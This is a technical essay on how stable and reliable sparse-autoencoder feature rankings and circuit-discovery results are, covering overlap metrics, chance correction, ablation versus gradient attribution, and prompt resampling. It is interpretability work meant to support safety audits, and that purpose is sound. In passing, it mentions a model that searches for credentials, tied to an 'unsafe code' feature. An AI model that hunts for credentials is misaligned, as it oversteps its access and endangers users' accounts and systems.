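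Correlating the scores themselves, instead of their ranks, gives small differences in the tail little weight. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) recommend this in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* for attribution to input words, using the Pearson correlation. In their toy example, two methods both give the word "great" by far the highest score in a seven-word film review but put the other six words in opposite orders. Kendall's $\tau$ is −0.43 and the Pearson correlation is 0.99. The high Pearson correlation is reasonable if only "great" matters, but that word accounts for all of the agreement, and without it the correlation would be −1. A high Pearson correlation between two sets of SAE scores could likewise come from a single dominant feature, and it wouldn't show that the other 99 are stable.

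### The top of the list and the cut-off

Disagreements about the highest-ranked features matter more than disagreements near the cutoff of a top-100 list. If the 100th and 101st features swap places, the estimated contribution of the selected set hardly changes, because their scores are often almost equal. If the top feature drops out, the set loses its largest estimated contribution, and often the feature that the safety argument is about.

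Overlap at $k$ doesn't distinguish between these cases. Rank-biased overlap does. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, introduced it for lists that may be incomplete or have only some items in common, such as the results of two search engines. It averages the overlap at every depth, giving less weight to greater depths:

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} O_d,$$

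where $O_d$ is the overlap between the top $d$ items of each ranking. The persistence parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. Their average depth is $1/(1-p)$, so $p = 0.98$ puts it at 50.

The table shows three small changes to a ranking, scored with $k = 100$ and $p = 0.98$. A feature that drops out falls to the bottom of the ranking, and every feature that was below it moves up one place.

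| Change | Overlap | Jaccard | Rank agreement | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100th feature drops out | 99% | 0.98 | 99% | 0.999 |
| 1st feature drops out | 99% | 0.98 | 0% | 0.92 |
| 1st and 2nd swap places | 100% | 1 | 98% | 0.98 |

Rank-biased overlap comes closest to treating these changes as a safety researcher would, but the user has to choose $p$. Vigna thinks its exponentially falling weights are reasonable for short lists but too steep for comparing very large rankings in full. This limitation matters little when only the top 100 features will be tested.

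Disagreement near the cut-off still matters for a claim of completeness, which a single strong feature at rank 101 can refute.

The choice of $k$ also affects the measured agreement. Kamp and colleagues found that agreement between methods generally rises as $k$ approaches the number of words in the sentence, because both lists eventually contain every word. They propose choosing $k$ separately for each sentence by counting the peaks in the scores along it. This doesn't work for SAE features, which have no natural order, but a researcher can instead put the cut-off at a gap in the sorted scores.

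Plotting agreement against $k$ is more informative than reporting it at a single cut-off. Kuncheva did this in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, using a spam-filtering task with 57 email properties to select from. When the selection procedure averaged 100 evaluations of each candidate set, all ten runs chose the frequency of the dollar sign first, but agreement dipped as soon as more features were included. A researcher who saw this pattern in an SAE ranking could rely on the first feature without relying on the rest of the list.

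### Agreement by chance

Some overlap would occur even if both lists were random. In one comparison, Krishna and colleagues took the top five of only seven input features. Any two such lists must share at least three features, and two random lists share 3.6 on average, so a feature agreement of 71% is no better than chance.

In general, if someone draws two sets of $k$ features at random from a pool of $N$, each feature in the first set has a probability of $k/N$ of being in the second, so the expected number of shared features is $k^2/N$. Kuncheva's index subtracts this number from the observed overlap and divides by the largest possible improvement on it:

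$$I = \frac{r - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}.$$

The chance-corrected index is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. If two top-3 lists from the same pool of ten features share two features, their overlap is 67%. Two random lists would share 0.9 features on average, so the index is $(2 - 0.9)/(3 - 0.9) = 1.1/2.1 = 0.52$.

For SAEs, the chance-corrected score depends on which features count as the pool. If the pool is a full dictionary of two million features, two random lists of $k = 100$ features would share 0.005 features on average. If the pool is only the features active on the prompts, and there are 1,000 of those, the lists would share 10 on average. Two lists that share 72 features score 0.72 with the larger pool and 0.69 with the smaller.

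The right pool is the set of features that the procedure could have selected. Under the zero-ablation formula, these are the active features, because an inactive feature can't reach the top 100 if at least 100 others have positive scores. The active pool can be much smaller than the dictionary. In the main experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, only 64 of 16,384 features are active on any one token. The pool for a set of prompts is larger because different tokens activate different features, and a researcher has to count it.

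OpenAI's projection variant also scores inactive features, so the pool isn't limited to active ones. But a chance baseline that treats all two million features as equally likely would be too low, because some directions may score highly on almost any prompt. A stricter baseline is the overlap with a list for an unrelated behaviour. If two lists for bad health advice share 72 features, but each also shares 40 with a list for flattery, much of the agreement isn't specific to health advice.

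Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, extended chance correction to any number of lists of any sizes. Suppose there are $m$ lists with an average length of $\bar{k}$, and let $q_j$ be the fraction of lists that contain feature $j$. Their measure is

$$\hat{\Phi} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j s_j^2}{\frac{\bar{k}}{N}\left(1 - \frac{\bar{k}}{N}\right)}, \qquad s_j^2 = \frac{m}{m-1}\,q_j(1-q_j).$$

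The variance $s_j^2$ is zero for a feature that appears in every list or in none, and highest for one that appears in half of them. The denominator is the average variance that random selection would produce. Nogueira and colleagues built the measure to have five properties:

- It works for lists of different lengths.
- It falls whenever the total variance of the selections rises.
- Its upper and lower bounds don't depend on $N$ or $k$.
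- It reaches its maximum if, and only if, all the lists are identical.
- Its expected value under random selection is constant, and here it is zero.

None of the 15 earlier measures that Nogueira and colleagues checked had all five properties. The Jaccard index lacks only the last. When all lists have the same length, $\hat{\Phi}$ equals the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs. It is identical to Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between raters such as doctors making diagnoses, which gives it an approximate confidence interval. They also borrow a scale from research on rater agreement, on which values below 0.40 are poor and those above 0.75 are excellent. The scale is a convention and doesn't establish how much stability a safety argument needs.

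The toy ranking shows how much the correction for chance can matter. Dropping each of the three prompts in turn gives the top-2 sets {A, B}, {A, B} and {A, C}. Their average overlap is 67% and their average Jaccard index is 0.56. (Converting that average Jaccard index to overlap gives 71%, because the formula is exact only for a single pair of lists.) But two random pairs from four features share one feature on average, so $\hat{\Phi}$ is only 0.33. Adding 96 features that are never active leaves the lists unchanged but raises $\hat{\Phi}$ to 0.66. Anyone who reports a chance-corrected figure should therefore also report the feature pool.

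### Agreement is not correctness

A procedure that doesn't use the model and always returns features 1 to 100 gets a perfect score on every set measure above, including the chance-corrected ones. Correcting for chance removes the agreement expected from random selection, but it doesn't show whether a procedure makes the same mistake every time.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), researchers looked for features associated with reasoning in Google's Gemma 3 and ranked them by three statistics. The three top-100 lists overlapped substantially, but the vast majority of the selected features responded to particular tokens or short stretches of context. The researchers found no genuine reasoning features under any ranking. The statistics agreed because all three were sensitive to the same confound.

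High agreement with a trusted reference is better evidence, though it can still mislead. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) compared circuits that ordinary attribution patching found in the language model GPT-2 small with circuits found by a version that uses integrated gradients. Both kinds shared most of their nodes (attention heads and processing blocks) with reference circuits found by causal interventions, but the integrated-gradients circuits were more faithful on many tasks. They conclude that "measuring overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness".

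Agreement between attribution methods also depends on the model being explained. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained small networks with an extra loss term that rewards agreement between two gradient-based attribution methods. On housing data, this raised pairwise rank agreement between two other methods, LIME and SmoothGrad, from 56% to 79%.

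## What changes when the attribution method changes

If a team keeps the same prompts and SAE but changes the scoring formula, its top 100 features can change for two reasons. The two formulas may estimate the same quantity, in which case at least one estimate is inaccurate, or they may measure different quantities, in which case both lists can be right. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what each score measures.

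### Ablation and its first-order estimate

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that score a model's inputs, illustrates saturation with the function $m(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. The same function can also illustrate saturation for an SAE feature, where $x$ is the feature's strength and $m$ is the model's output, such as the probability of a misaligned answer. The output rises steeply from zero and is almost flat by $x = 1$.

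Suppose the feature has strength 1 on the current prompt, and on other text it is 0 or 1 equally often, so its mean is 0.5. The table shows how far the output falls under each kind of ablation, next to the first-order estimate, which is the gradient at $x = 1$ ($5e^{-5} \approx 0.034$) times the change in $x$.

| Replacement for $x = 1$ | Exact fall in output | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
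| Zero | 0.993 | 0.034 |
| Mean (0.5) | 0.075 | 0.017 |
| Resample (0 or 1), on average | 0.497 | 0.017 |

The exact effects are all correct, but they differ by a factor of up to 13 because each ablation method measures something different. Zero ablation measures how much the output depends on the feature being present at all. Mean ablation measures how much the output depends on the feature being stronger than usual, so a feature that is equally strong on all text scores zero, however much the output depends on it. Resample ablation compares the feature's value on this prompt with its values on other prompts. If the output were a linear function of $x$, the mean and resample effects would be the same on average.

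The first-order estimates are wrong, at least as estimates of these ablations. For zero ablation, the estimate is about 29 times too small, and an error that large can reverse a ranking. For example, a second feature that also has strength 1 and adds 0.1 to the output linearly would score 0.1 under both methods. The first-order method would rank it well above the saturated feature, while ablation would rank it far below.

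The first-order estimate can also be too large. If a researcher starts from a prompt where $x = 0$ and patches in the value 1, the estimate is 5 because the gradient at $x = 0$ is 5, but the output rises by only 0.993.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient over the whole path between the reference value $r$ and the feature's actual strength $f_j$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (f_j - r)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_j}\big(r + \alpha(f_j - r)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

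For a single variable, this is exactly $m(f_j) - m(r)$, so integrated gradients would reproduce the middle column of the table. Marks and colleagues approximate the integral with ten points, which was practical because their models were small.

With several features, the score also depends on which other features change along the path. Suppose two features $a$ and $b$ can each produce the behaviour alone, so that $m = a + b - ab$, and both have strength 1. Removing either one leaves $m$ unchanged, and its first-order score is also zero. But if both features increase together from 0 to 1, integrated gradients gives each a score of 0.5, because the gradient for each is $1-\alpha$ when both equal $\alpha$, and this averages to one half. The 0.5 splits the credit between the two features and doesn't predict the effect of ablating $a$.

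*GRANITE* (2026), a method for finding where explanations of a model's inputs agree, separates disagreement caused by how attribution methods replace missing inputs from disagreement caused by how they treat joint effects like the term $ab$.

### Conductance and relevance propagation

Much work on circuits uses integrated gradients in another way. The researcher moves the model's *input* from a corrupted prompt $x_0$ to a clean prompt $x_1$ and scores a unit somewhere inside the model. Let $\alpha$ run from 0 to 1 along that path, and let $a(\alpha)$ be the unit's activation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, compare integrated gradients with an older score called conductance. In this notation, the two are

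$$\mathrm{IG}(a) = \big(a(1)-a(0)\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,d\alpha, \qquad \mathrm{Cond}(a) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,\frac{da}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients give equal weight to the gradient at every point on the path, even where the unit's activation hardly changes, while conductance weights each gradient by how fast the activation is changing at that point.

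A small example shows how this affects rankings. Suppose unit $a$ follows $a = \alpha^2$ and adds $a^2$ to the output, while unit $b$ follows $b = \alpha$ and adds $0.8b$. Over the whole path, $a$ adds 1 and $b$ adds 0.8. Conductance gives exactly these values. Integrated gradients give $a$ only $\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha = 0.67$ and so rank $b$ first. Wu and colleagues prove the general result. If the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always puts the branches in the order of their patching effects, and integrated gradients sometimes don't. (They build a circuit-finding method, CEAP, on conductance.)

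This problem goes away when the researcher interpolates the feature's own strength, as in the formula for $\mathrm{IG}_j$. The strength then changes at a constant rate, so the two scores are equal.

Relevance propagation starts from the output rather than from an ablation and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that feed it in proportion to their contributions. Sarpong and Commey list conditions under which a common version equals the gradient times the input: a network of ReLU units (which set negative values to zero) with no bias terms, the same rule at every layer, and a reference of zero. Under those conditions, relevance propagation would give the same ranking as the first-order score. Language models don't meet them, because attention layers work differently, so the two rankings can differ.

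### The disagreement problem

The best-known evidence that attribution methods disagree concerns model inputs, not SAE features. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets covering criminal defendants, loan applicants, news sentences and photographs. Two of these methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, perturb the input and measure how the model's output changes. The other four use gradients: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input), gradient times input, and integrated gradients.

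On the news sentences, the comparison covered the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but the overlap between lists was higher, reaching 61% for the plain gradient and gradient times input. On photographs, the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001, while LIME and KernelSHAP, which score larger patches of the image, shared 95% of their top patches. In a separate online study of how practitioners resolve such conflicts, 86% of responses were either an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing what to do.

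On the data about defendants, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but each method in one pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the other. One would expect this pattern if the two pairs measured different things. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad estimate how the output would respond to a small change in an input, while gradient times input and integrated gradients estimate how much the input contributed, compared with a reference.

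*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists the quantity that each family of methods implicitly estimates, and distinguishes local sensitivity from contribution relative to a baseline chosen by the analyst. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a reference, a path and the other choices that define the score. Otherwise, it reflects differences in those choices.

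This explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. Kamp and colleagues scored words in pairs of sentences and found that gradient times input and integrated gradients agreed poorly with every other method and with each other, although both estimate contributions. The principle is also too strong, because an analyst can learn things about the model by comparing scores that they would miss by computing only one. If zero ablation gives a feature a large score and mean ablation gives it almost none, the model relies on something that is nearly always present. If the first-order score is much smaller than the zero-ablation effect, the output has saturated.

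### The impossibility theorem

Sarpong and Commey also write that, according to a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022), no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which makes disagreement between methods unavoidable. The theorem is actually about how much one can infer about a model from an attribution score.

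It covers methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the reference. It is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, so the properties are compatible.

Now suppose that somebody uses the scores to decide whether a hypothesis about the model is true, for example that slightly raising an input would raise the output. Let sensitivity be the probability of accepting the hypothesis when it is true, and specificity the probability of rejecting it when it is false, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any complete and linear method,

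$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Accepting the hypothesis at random, with any fixed probability, achieves equality, so in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing. The theorem assumes, roughly, that the hypothesis concerns the model's behaviour near the input and that the class of models is rich enough that a model's behaviour there does not determine its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy the second condition.

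A one-input example illustrates the idea of the proof. Let the reference be 0 and the input 1. One model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1. Another's rises to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. Any complete method gives the input a score of 1 in both models, because the output differs from the reference output by 1 in both. Yet raising the input a little further raises the first output and lowers the second. The plain gradient, which is not complete, distinguishes the models because it is 1 for the first and −2 for the second.

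So the theorem gives no reason to expect integrated gradients and ablation to disagree, and in this example they agree perfectly. It is a reason not to use a contribution score to answer a question about small changes. For SAE features, a large zero-ablation score supports the claim that removing the feature would reduce the behaviour, but it is poor evidence that turning the feature up would increase it. For example, Anthropic's feature for unsafe code suppressed a search for credentials whether researchers turned it up or down.

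### Exact and estimated effects on circuit edges

Most measurements of these errors in real language models concern circuit edges. An early one comes from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, which introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), the first-order method for edges. They found that EAP scores correlated fairly weakly with exact patching effects ($R^2$ = 0.27) and concluded that EAP overestimated effects by about a factor of two. For the worst outlier, they traced the output along the path to the corrupted value and found that it flattened out, like the saturating function when $x$ starts at 0.

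Méloux and colleagues studied the problem more systematically, using three standard tasks on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In *indirect object identification*, the model has to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. In *subject-verb agreement*, it has to choose the verb form that matches a noun. In *Greater-Than*, it has to choose a year later than one in the prompt.

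The exact patching effect of every edge on every input was computed only for GPT-2 small, because the larger models would have required too much compute. The effects varied across inputs, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. For EAP's estimates of the same effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The attribution method affects how many prompts researchers need for a ranking. The relative error of an average over $n$ prompts is the ratio of standard deviation to mean, divided by $\sqrt{n}$. With 100 prompts, this error is about 5% for the exact effect of a typical edge and more than 10% for the gradient estimate. Doubling the ratio quadruples the number of prompts needed for the same precision.

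Méloux and colleagues attribute the increase to noise added by the approximation, but their plots also allow another explanation. EAP's scores generally had both a lower standard deviation and a lower mean than the exact effects, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean rose because the mean fell proportionally more. Saturation would have this effect by pushing some scores towards zero. That is also an error, but using more prompts would not remove it.

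### Seven configurations on one model

Méloux and colleagues also looked for circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with seven configurations of the same software. The configurations differ in how they estimate an edge's effect, whether they combine scores with a sum or a median, and what they substitute for an edge's normal value (the value from a corrupted prompt, or one of two kinds of average). The researchers compared each circuit with the task's "median" circuit, which is one of the seven.

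The reported Jaccard indices and circuit sizes together determine how many edges any two circuits share. The lowest index on indirect object identification, 0.071, is between circuits of 9 and 6 edges that share 1 of 14 distinct edges. The lowest on Greater-Than, 0.086, is between circuits of 10 and 28 edges that share 3 of 35 distinct edges. The table gives shared-edge counts, calculated the same way, for every configuration. "15 of 23" means that 15 of the circuit's 23 edges are also in the median circuit.

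| Estimate, combination, replacement | Greater-Than (median circuit: 28 edges) | Indirect object (6 edges) | Agreement (25 edges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, corrupted | 15 of 23 | 2 of 3 | 15 of 18 |
| IG over activations, sum, corrupted | 4 of 17 | 2 of 12 | 17 of 24 |
| IG over inputs, median, corrupted | 3 of 10 | 6 of 6 | 21 of 21 |
| IG over inputs, sum, mean | 28 of 28 | 2 of 7 | 24 of 24 |
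| IG over inputs, sum, mean by position | 14 of 33 | 6 of 6 | 21 of 22 |
| IG over inputs, sum, corrupted | 16 of 16 | 2 of 7 | 25 of 25 |
| Gradient at both ends, sum, corrupted | 13 of 16 | 1 of 9 | 15 of 16 |

The edge counts are more informative than the Jaccard indices. On Greater-Than, the circuit from "IG over inputs, sum, corrupted" has an index of only 0.571 with the median circuit, even though the median circuit contains all 16 of its edges. The index is low because the median circuit is larger. In the most extreme case, from the Llama-3.2-1B results, a circuit of 7 edges has an index of 0.016 with a circuit of 448 edges that contains all 7.

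Other disagreements are real. Those 16 edges all lie inside the median circuit, so any circuit that shares only a few edges with the median circuit shares at most that many with the 16. Interpolating activations instead of inputs, with everything else the same, therefore replaced at least 12 of the 16 edges on Greater-Than. Both versions are meant to estimate the same patching effect, so at least one of them estimates it badly. Taking a median instead of a sum replaced at least 13 of the 16, but on subject-verb agreement the same change removed only 4 of 25 edges.

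The figure of 1 edge in 14 is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all seven circuits for indirect object identification gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of inputs. There is little reason to expect two circuits to show the same mechanism for a behaviour that neither reproduces. The Greater-Than circuits are better evidence, because most gave a different answer from the full model on only about 20% of inputs.

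Some edges recur more consistently than these pairwise comparisons suggest. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, varying the data, estimator, replacement value and selection rule together. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges appeared in any circuit. The most common edge appeared in 92% of circuits, but the eighth most common appeared in only 65%.

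### How far this applies to SAE features

For SAE features, the closest comparison is by Marks and colleagues, who plotted estimated against exact effects for features in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on 30 sentences. First-order estimates were generally good, but they were too small for the first layer's MLP (its feed-forward block) and the early layers of the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. Integrated gradients improved these estimates considerably. This fits with Guo and colleagues' finding that gradients nearly always predict the right sign. But the plot compares scores one feature at a time, so it doesn't show how many features the top 100 by gradient would share with the top 100 by ablation.

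Gradients may work better on features than on edges because a straight-line approximation is more accurate over a smaller change. Patching an edge replaces everything that one component sends to another, whereas ablating a feature moves the activation along a single direction, usually by less. OpenAI also computed its scores in middle layers, which avoids the early layers where the approximation was least accurate.

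Effects are likely to vary more across inputs for SAE features than for edges. Suppose a feature is active on a fraction $q$ of prompts and has the same exact effect on each, and no effect on the rest. The standard deviation of its effect across all prompts, divided by the mean, is then $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$. This ratio is 1 for a feature active on half the prompts and 3 for one active on a tenth, before any estimation error. So the ratio of one half that Méloux and colleagues found for exact edge effects should not be assumed to hold for SAE features.

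Circuits also have a source of instability that a ranked feature set lacks. The usual procedure keeps the highest-scoring edges, then removes any edge left without a connection on either side, so losing one edge can remove others. By contrast, if one feature drops out of a top 100, exactly one other replaces it.

Gradients do much worse at predicting how one feature affects *other features*. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) set single features to zero in Pythia-70M and compared the resulting changes in the next layer's features with first-order gradient predictions. The median error was 0.739, on a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is as bad as predicting no change.

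The main cause of the large error is the TopK rule, which keeps only the strongest features. Removing one feature changed which features the next SAE kept in 84% of cases, but the standard prediction assumes this selection stays the same. When Li reselected the features using the predicted scores, the error fell to 0.121. But these corrected features were worse at predicting how the model's preference between verb forms would change, because swapping features in and out exaggerates the change in the underlying activation. The large error is therefore a problem for tracing how one feature leads to another, but it doesn't affect a ranking like OpenAI's, which goes from a feature's direction to the model's output without passing through a second SAE.

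### Error or a different question

If two methods use the same reference value, output measure and rule for combining prompts, and differ only in how they estimate a feature's effect, then when they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. First-order scores, integrated gradients along a feature's own path, and exact ablation can differ only in this way. Exact ablation is the standard for the other two, so a team can resolve a disagreement between them by ablating the disputed features. For example, if two lists of 100 features share 70, then 60 features appear on only one list, and ablating each of those on 35 prompts takes only 2,100 runs of the model.

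An ablation used to check an attribution score has to use the same reference value as the score. OpenAI's projection score estimates the effect of moving the activation's component along a feature's direction to its average, so the check should make that move rather than set the feature to zero. Zero ablation might give a quite different ranking, but that wouldn't show that the estimate was wrong.

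Changing the reference value or output measure, or replacing a mean with a median, alters what an attribution score measures. Méloux and colleagues make this point about one of their own experiments, in which they corrupted prompts with random noise and found that the selected edges depended on the amount of noise. The components that respond to a small disturbance may differ from those that respond to a large one.

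In these cases, the safety argument should determine the method. A developer who plans to delete a feature from a deployed model needs to know the effect of zero ablation. For a developer who plans to change the feature only slightly, the plain gradient is more relevant. A researcher who wants to explain why a model misbehaves on some prompts but not on others should use a reference taken from the prompts where it behaves well, since a feature that is equally active on both can't explain the difference.

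If researchers claim that certain features "drive" a behaviour without specifying a reference value, readers may assume that any reasonable value would give the same list. If zero ablation and mean ablation select different features, that assumption is false, even when both sets of scores are exact. The researchers can defend their claim by saying that the two methods answer different questions, but only if they stated beforehand which question they were asking.

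## What changes when the prompts are resampled or rephrased

A team that has chosen an attribution method, a reference value and an SAE still has to choose prompts, and a different sample would give different average attribution scores for the features. Part of the difference is sampling noise, which shrinks as the team adds prompts. But the model may also process a rephrased prompt differently, and adding prompts with the original wording won't show whether it does.

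### How many prompts a ranking needs

Suppose the standard deviation of a feature's scores across prompts equals their mean, $\mu$. An average over $n$ independent prompts then has a standard error of $\mu/\sqrt{n}$. OpenAI collected 35 pairs for bad health advice, and that many prompts would give a standard error of 17% of the mean. The 148 it collected for undue validation would give 8%.

Features near the cut-off are much closer together than that. If scores fall in inverse proportion to rank, the 100th and 101st features differ by 1%. When the errors in their averages are independent, the difference between the averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2}\,\mu/\sqrt{n}$. For a 1% difference to equal two standard errors,

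$$0.01\,\mu = 2\sqrt{2}\,\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = 80{,}000.$$

In practice, researchers score both features on the same prompts, so the errors are correlated. If their scores have a correlation of $\rho$ across prompts, the comparison needs $80{,}000\,(1-\rho)$ prompts, or 8,000 when $\rho = 0.9$. A high correlation is plausible if some prompts give every feature a large score. Two features that are active on different prompts have a negative correlation, and separating them takes more than 80,000 prompts. Correlation between the prompts themselves also raises the number needed, because ten near-copies of one prompt provide little more information than the original.

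This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real dictionary. A safety argument doesn't need to establish which of two nearly equal features is stronger; it depends more on how much of the list would change. Under the same assumptions, with normally distributed errors that are independent across features, a feature of true rank $r$ makes the top 100 when its relative error exceeds $r/100 - 1$. The expected number of features that make the first list but miss the second is then $100 \times 0.17/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 10. Two samples of 35 prompts would therefore produce lists that share about 90 features, although neither sample could establish the order near the cut-off.

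That figure is sensitive to the assumptions. The lists would share about 80 features if scores fell with the square root of rank, and about 70 if scores fell in inverse proportion to rank but each feature were active on only a tenth of the prompts.

### Resampled circuits

For real models, the main measurements concern circuit edges. Méloux and colleagues repeated their circuit search on bootstrap samples of an original dataset, on new datasets of the same kind, and on paraphrased prompts. The mean Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 on new datasets and 0.799 under paraphrase. Circuits of equal size with these indices would share about 72%, 88% and 89% of their edges.

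| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run |
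| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run |

The overall means cover different tasks because the researchers didn't paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts. On the five rows with all three results, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. The perfect scores for GPT-2 small are unimpressive because the circuit was a single edge in nearly every configuration the researchers tried on that task.

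Méloux and colleagues conclude that stability gets worse in larger models. The bootstrap results on indirect object identification support this, since GPT-2 small scores 0.67 and the Llama models score 0.39 and 0.34. With new datasets the gap is much smaller, and the base Llama model almost matches GPT-2 small.

### Why the bootstrap gives the lowest overlap

The bootstrap circuits agree least, which is surprising because they all come from one original dataset. Repeated prompts are an obvious possible cause. A bootstrap dataset contains about 63% of the original prompts, some two or more times. In the toy ranking of features A to D, 30% of bootstrap datasets would omit prompt 3, which would change the selected features from A and B to A and C.

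But repeating prompts shouldn't make averages noisier than drawing new ones does. If the scores in the original dataset of $n$ prompts have a standard deviation of $s$, bootstrap averages vary around the original average with a variance of $s^2/n$. Averages over new datasets of the same size vary around the population mean by about the same amount. So repeated prompts alone can't explain a drop from 0.79 to 0.56.

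The circuits' error rates suggest another explanation, because resampling evidently didn't cause the errors. On indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Méloux and colleagues take the high bootstrap error as evidence that circuits generalise poorly to small changes in the data. But when they compared attribution methods on a fixed dataset, the circuit from the standard integrated-gradients method already differed from the full model on 65% of inputs. The bootstrap and fixed-dataset error rates were both 69% for the instruction-tuned model and both 11% for GPT-2 small.

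The newly generated datasets probably differ from the original in content, size or both, so the comparison mixes the effect of resampling with the effect of changing the data. This probably doesn't fully explain the gap in overlap, which is still considerable on Greater-Than even though the error rates are similar under the bootstrap and on new datasets. Either way, the results are a poor reason to think rephrasing prompts is safer than resampling them.

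The selection rule may magnify small changes in the scores under all three procedures. It starts with the 30 highest-scoring edges and adds more, up to 2,000, until they connect the model's input to its output. One edge that drops in the ranking can therefore change the size of the circuit. A top-100 feature list has a fixed size, so its overlap could be higher than these figures even if the scores were equally noisy.

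### The counterfactual and the reporting bar

The circuit found also depends on the choice of counterfactual, the corrupted prompt used for patching. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts in GPT-2 small with random noise at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The variation in overlap between circuits, relative to the mean overlap, peaked at an amplitude of about 0.2. They recommend trying a range of amplitudes and reporting where the circuit changes. For an SAE ranking that takes its reference values from a second prompt, the equivalent check is to vary how much that prompt differs from the first.

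They also suggest that a circuit should have a mean pairwise Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets, as a minimum, to be called stable. They stress that this standard is tentative. Of their eight bootstrap results in the table, only the one for the single-edge circuit meets it.

A Jaccard similarity below 0.8 is a reasonable cause for caution, but a top-100 feature list could pass that bar and still be unsuitable for a safety argument. Two such lists can score 0.8 even if each has 11 features that the other lacks, and one of those features might be the one the argument is about.

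### Reducing the noise

Wu and colleagues try to reduce the noise by improving the score. Their method, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), replaces the integrated gradients used in the standard method, EAP-IG, with conductance.

Their theorem that conductance ranks separate branches by patching effect, a property they call additive order preservation, has a short proof. If the output is $F = \sum_b f_b(y_b)$, only branch $b$ depends on $y_b$. With $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1 along the path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one,

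$$\mathrm{Cond}(y_b) = \int_0^1 \nabla f_b(y_b)\cdot\frac{dy_b}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha = f_b\big(y_b(1)\big) - f_b\big(y_b(0)\big) = \Delta f_b.$$

The score equals $\Delta f_b$, the patching effect itself, so it must give the right order.

CEAP takes no more compute than EAP-IG. Both divide the path into steps (200 in the main experiments) and take a gradient at each.

The theorem is about accuracy, and an inaccurate score can still be stable. But if the errors from integrated gradients vary from prompt to prompt, they add to the spread of the scores, so removing them should make the scores more stable. To test this, the researchers drew four subsamples of 1,000 prompts without replacement from datasets of roughly 10,000 for the three standard tasks, and compared the resulting circuits in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. They did this separately for each prompt template. Across the range of circuit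 sizes, CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG's or more.

Overlap alone doesn't show that a circuit is right, so Wu and colleagues also checked whether CEAP's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour. The circuits did, but not consistently better than EAP-IG's. Real networks don't keep their branches separate, and patching the excluded edges moves activations off the path on which the method scored the edges. Conductance offers no improvement for SAE features if the researcher already interpolates each feature's own strength.

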